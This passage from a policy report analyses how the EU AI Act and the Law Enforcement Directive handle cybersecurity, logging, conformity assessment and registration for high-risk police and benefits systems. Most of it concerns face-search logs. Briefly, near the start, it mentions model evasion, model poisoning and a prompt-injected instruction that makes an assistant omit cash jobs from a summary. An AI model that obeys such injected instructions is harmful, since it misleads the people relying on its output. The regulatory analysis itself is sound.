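| Model evasion | The roofer disguises a round number | How many attempts the system must withstand |
| Confidentiality attacks | An attacker tests whether Noor was in the training data | Whether to use differential privacy, and at what ε |

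The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components, while the NIST catalogue uses it to mean control over a model's parameters. The two meanings overlap, but a test for one may not cover the other.

Article 15 probably covers prompt injection, although the text does not name it, because an injected instruction that makes an assistant leave cash jobs out of a summary is an input designed to cause a mistake. Insider misuse fits less well. An officer who looks up his former wife is not an unauthorised third party and does not need to exploit a technical flaw. The logging rules are more relevant to this kind of misuse.

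The 2026 amendment also added a link to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that law's conditions now counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, though not those on accuracy and robustness. This should spare suppliers a second set of paperwork. The link is less useful to an agency that builds a model only for itself, because the Cyber Resilience Act mainly covers products that companies sell. Most of that law's duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the duties for Annex III systems.

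### The missing technical standards

The law leaves most of the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, regulators presume that it has met the requirements the standard covers. This *presumption of conformity* applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

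The draft standards are prEN 18282 on AI cybersecurity and prEN ISO/IEC 24970 on logging. Neither is known to have reached the Official Journal by late November 2026. The European Union gave late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among its reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. In July, Data Protection Report still described the AI Act standards as unpublished and said the postponement would give the standards committee time to publish them.

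EN 304 223 is already a published European standard, but that status alone does not create the presumption of conformity. Agencies can use it in the meantime, and it would probably give them much of the evidence they will need later.

The delay matters most for phrases such as "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible". If a company tests its face search with only 30 altered photographs and finds no failure, a regulator cannot tell from Article 15 whether that is enough. A good standard could set a minimum test.

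The dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the legislators chose fixed dates and advises companies not to plan on another extension. If standards are missing, the Commission can write *common specifications* instead.

### What the AI Act requires in a log

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. For most systems, the article does not list the fields to record, so providers have to work out which events are relevant.

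Remote biometric identification has a minimum list:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data for any search that led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

The last item refers to a form of human redundancy in Article 14, which bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can remove this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. A police force may therefore have only one verifier to record, or none under this rule.

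The minimum list has other gaps. If a force runs 4,000 face searches in six months and 800 lead to a match, the list covers the input photographs for those 800 but not for the other 3,200. If an officer uploads a picture of his ex-wife's new partner and finds no match, the log does not have to show whose face he was looking for. It does not have to name the officer either, because the fourth item covers the people who verify a result, not the person who runs the search.

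*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, errors and other system events are not enough for work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In a face search, a log with two names shows who was responsible for checking the match, but the second officer may have copied the first. Recording each officer's answer before either sees the other's would be better evidence that they checked separately.

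### How long the logs last

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can set a different period, according to the text published by activeMind.legal.

With a cloud service, the supplier may hold the log. The police may then have little "under their control" to keep, and the supplier may delete the log after the minimum period. The contract should give the police a copy or require the supplier to keep the log for longer.

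Six months of logs would have covered the Medicare intrusion but not all of the Indianapolis searches, so a police force could reasonably conclude that its purpose requires keeping logs for longer.

Deployers must also monitor how a high-risk system operates and report risks to the provider, but for police this duty does not cover *sensitive operational data*. Data falls into this category if it relates to preventing, detecting or prosecuting crime and its disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The exception protects investigations, although a force could use it too broadly. None of these articles expressly requires anyone to check a regular sample of searches against case files, a check that Indianapolis had neglected.

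### What police logs must already show

Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive covers ordinary police databases as well as AI. EU countries must require logs of at least six operations on personal data in automated systems: collecting, altering, consulting, disclosing, combining and erasing it. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time. As far as possible, it must also identify the person who consulted or disclosed the data and whoever received it.

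Police may use these logs only to check whether processing was lawful, to monitor themselves, to keep the data secure and intact, and in criminal proceedings. They must give the logs to the data protection authority on request. The article sets no minimum retention period, so how long police must keep the logs depends on national law.

The directive complements the AI Act by focusing on the officer and the reason, while the AI Act focuses on the search and the verification. Suppose that in February 2028 Detective Marek has a shop-camera picture of an unknown robber. She searches the custody photographs, two colleagues confirm a match, and she sends the suspect's name to a prosecutor. The following log entry would meet the minimum lists in both laws.

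| Field | Sample entry | AI Act | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of use | 14 February 2028, 10.02 to 10.09 | Required | Date and time required |
| Database searched | Custody photographs | Required | Not specified |
| Input that led to a match | Shop camera, image 6 | Required | Not specified |
| People who verified the result | Brandt and Okafor | Required | Not specified |
| Person who searched | Detective Marek | Not specified | Required as far as possible |
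| Justification | To identify the suspect in a robbery on 12 February | Not specified | Required |
| Disclosure and recipient | Prosecutor Weiss, 10.31 | Not specified | Required, recipient as far as possible |
| Case number, confirmed by the case system | R-417 | **Neither** | **Neither** |
| Similarity score and match threshold | 83 and 75 | **Neither by name** | **Neither** |
| Model version | 4.1 | **Neither by name** | **Neither** |
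| Each verifier's separate answer | Brandt yes, 10.06; Okafor yes, 10.08 | **Neither** | **Neither** |
| Hash linking the entry to the previous one | 929 | **Neither** | **Neither** |

The score, threshold and version could still fall under Article 12's general duty to record relevant events. A careful provider should record them without waiting for the standard.

The Flock cases suggest that the case number is the most useful of the extra fields. The AI Act separately requires police to document each use of this kind of face search in the relevant police file, but neither law requires the software to confirm that the case exists before running the search.

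The justification may also tell a reviewer less than the table suggests. The directive's preamble allows it to be inferred from the identity of the person who consulted the data. A log might therefore name Marek without giving her reason for searching, and a reviewer would have to infer it from her duties. That would show little about Dale, who has valid duties but an improper reason. Britain put the directive into its own law before leaving the EU, and in 2025 it legislated to remove the justification from its logging rule. That is understandable if officers only type "investigation", but requiring a case number and checking it would be a better remedy.

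### Enforcement of the older rule

EU countries had to apply the directive from May 2018. For old databases, they could postpone the logging rule until May 2023 if compliance took disproportionate effort, and in exceptional cases until 6 May 2026 at the latest. The last extensions ended a few months ago, so some police databases may have gone without full logs for eight years.

In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Spain to pay €15 million for failing to put the directive into national law. The penalty concerned the whole directive, so it is poor evidence of how well police keep logs. No comparable penalty for missing logs is widely known. Data protection authorities may have corrected logging problems without publicity, but there is no public record from which other forces could learn.

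The AI Act may have a similar weakness. Each EU country decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined. Where a country allows no fines, its regulator will have to rely on orders, publicity and the power to stop an unlawful use.

### Who checks the provider's work

A *conformity assessment* shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must complete it before release, sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE marking, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Like US authorization, the assessment comes before the system is used. However, the provider carries out or arranges the assessment, while in the US an official signs the authorization for the agency that will run the system.

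For most systems in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance by checking its quality management, technical documentation and development process against the requirements. A company that sells police a reoffending risk score can do this without an outside assessor, as can a city that builds its own benefits model.

Biometric systems are the exception. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications may assess the system itself or use an outside body. If none exist, or the provider has not fully applied them, it must use an outside body. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will put into service, the national market surveillance authority acts as the outside body. In these fields, that authority is usually the data protection authority or another body with similar independence.

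The delay in standards has one protective effect, because a police face search system will need outside assessment if there are no standards or common specifications. Once standards cover all the requirements, the provider may assess its own system. That will save time and money, but police may then use a system that nobody independent has tested. A police force could still require an outside test in its contract.

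A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. If a provider stated in advance that police may set a match threshold between 70 and 80, moving it from 75 to 78 should need no new assessment. Lowering it to 50 could produce many more false matches and might well need one.

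In an emergency that threatens life or public security, police may start using a system before it has passed its conformity assessment, but they must request permission without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

### The register that the public cannot see

Providers must register most systems in Annex III in an EU database, and public authorities must register their own use. An authority may not use a high-risk system that the provider should have registered but has not. The public will be able to read the entries for benefits systems, but entries for policing, migration and border control go into a secure section open only to the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems.

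The secure section also contains less information. Police suppliers provide seven of the 13 standard items, including the system's name, purpose and status. They leave out the description of the system's data and operating logic, which a public entry for a benefits model must include. Regulators can ask for the full documentation, which is not in the register.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the section closed. A complete list of police systems and their suppliers would help a foreign intelligence service choose its targets. A smuggler who learned which countries use a particular risk model could change his route. Leaving out the operating logic also limits the damage if someone breaks into the register. The supervisors who can read the entries are independent of the police.

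The case against closing the register is stronger for basic facts, such as a system's name and general purpose. These rarely help an evader lower their score, and without them people may not know there is anything to challenge. Journalists found the bias in Rotterdam's model only because they knew the model existed and could ask for it. Supervisors may also have too few staff to examine every system, so closing the register shuts out outsiders who might notice a problem first.

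A compromise would be to publish each system's purpose, the type of authority using it and the outcome of its assessment, while keeping suppliers and technical details secret. An authority could delay an entry that would expose a current operation, and an independent body would decide for how long. The Act does not stop countries from publishing more in their own registers.

The amendment also removed the summary of reasons from the entry a provider has to register when it claims an exception from the high-risk rules. The provider must still document its reasons, and a regulator can ask to see them, but the regulator must first know which claims look doubtful.

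### Systems already in use

The December 2027 date does not bring every existing system under the Act at once:

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Existing system whose design changes significantly after that date | From the change |
| Other existing system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| AI in an existing large EU database, such as Eurodac | By 31 December 2030 |

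Eurodac holds the fingerprints and other biometric data of asylum seekers and irregular migrants. According to SpringLex's copy of the Act, these databases also include the Entry/Exit System, which records travellers from outside the EU as they cross its external borders. The longer deadline covers AI components that enter service before 2 August 2027.

A police force that starts using a face search on 1 December 2027 could have 32 months before it must comply. Under the amendment, the relevant date is when a type and model was first used anywhere in the EU, so another force could buy the same unchanged product in 2029 and still have until August 2030. This rule spares suppliers from certifying identical copies at different times, but also gives them a reason to release products just before the deadline.

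It could also discourage useful changes. Suppose a supplier finds that its face search is easy to fool and that the best repair is a new model. If the repair counts as a significant change, the supplier must meet all the high-risk requirements immediately, so it may choose a smaller repair that leaves part of the weakness in place. Regulators could reduce this problem by explaining early which security updates they will treat as minor.
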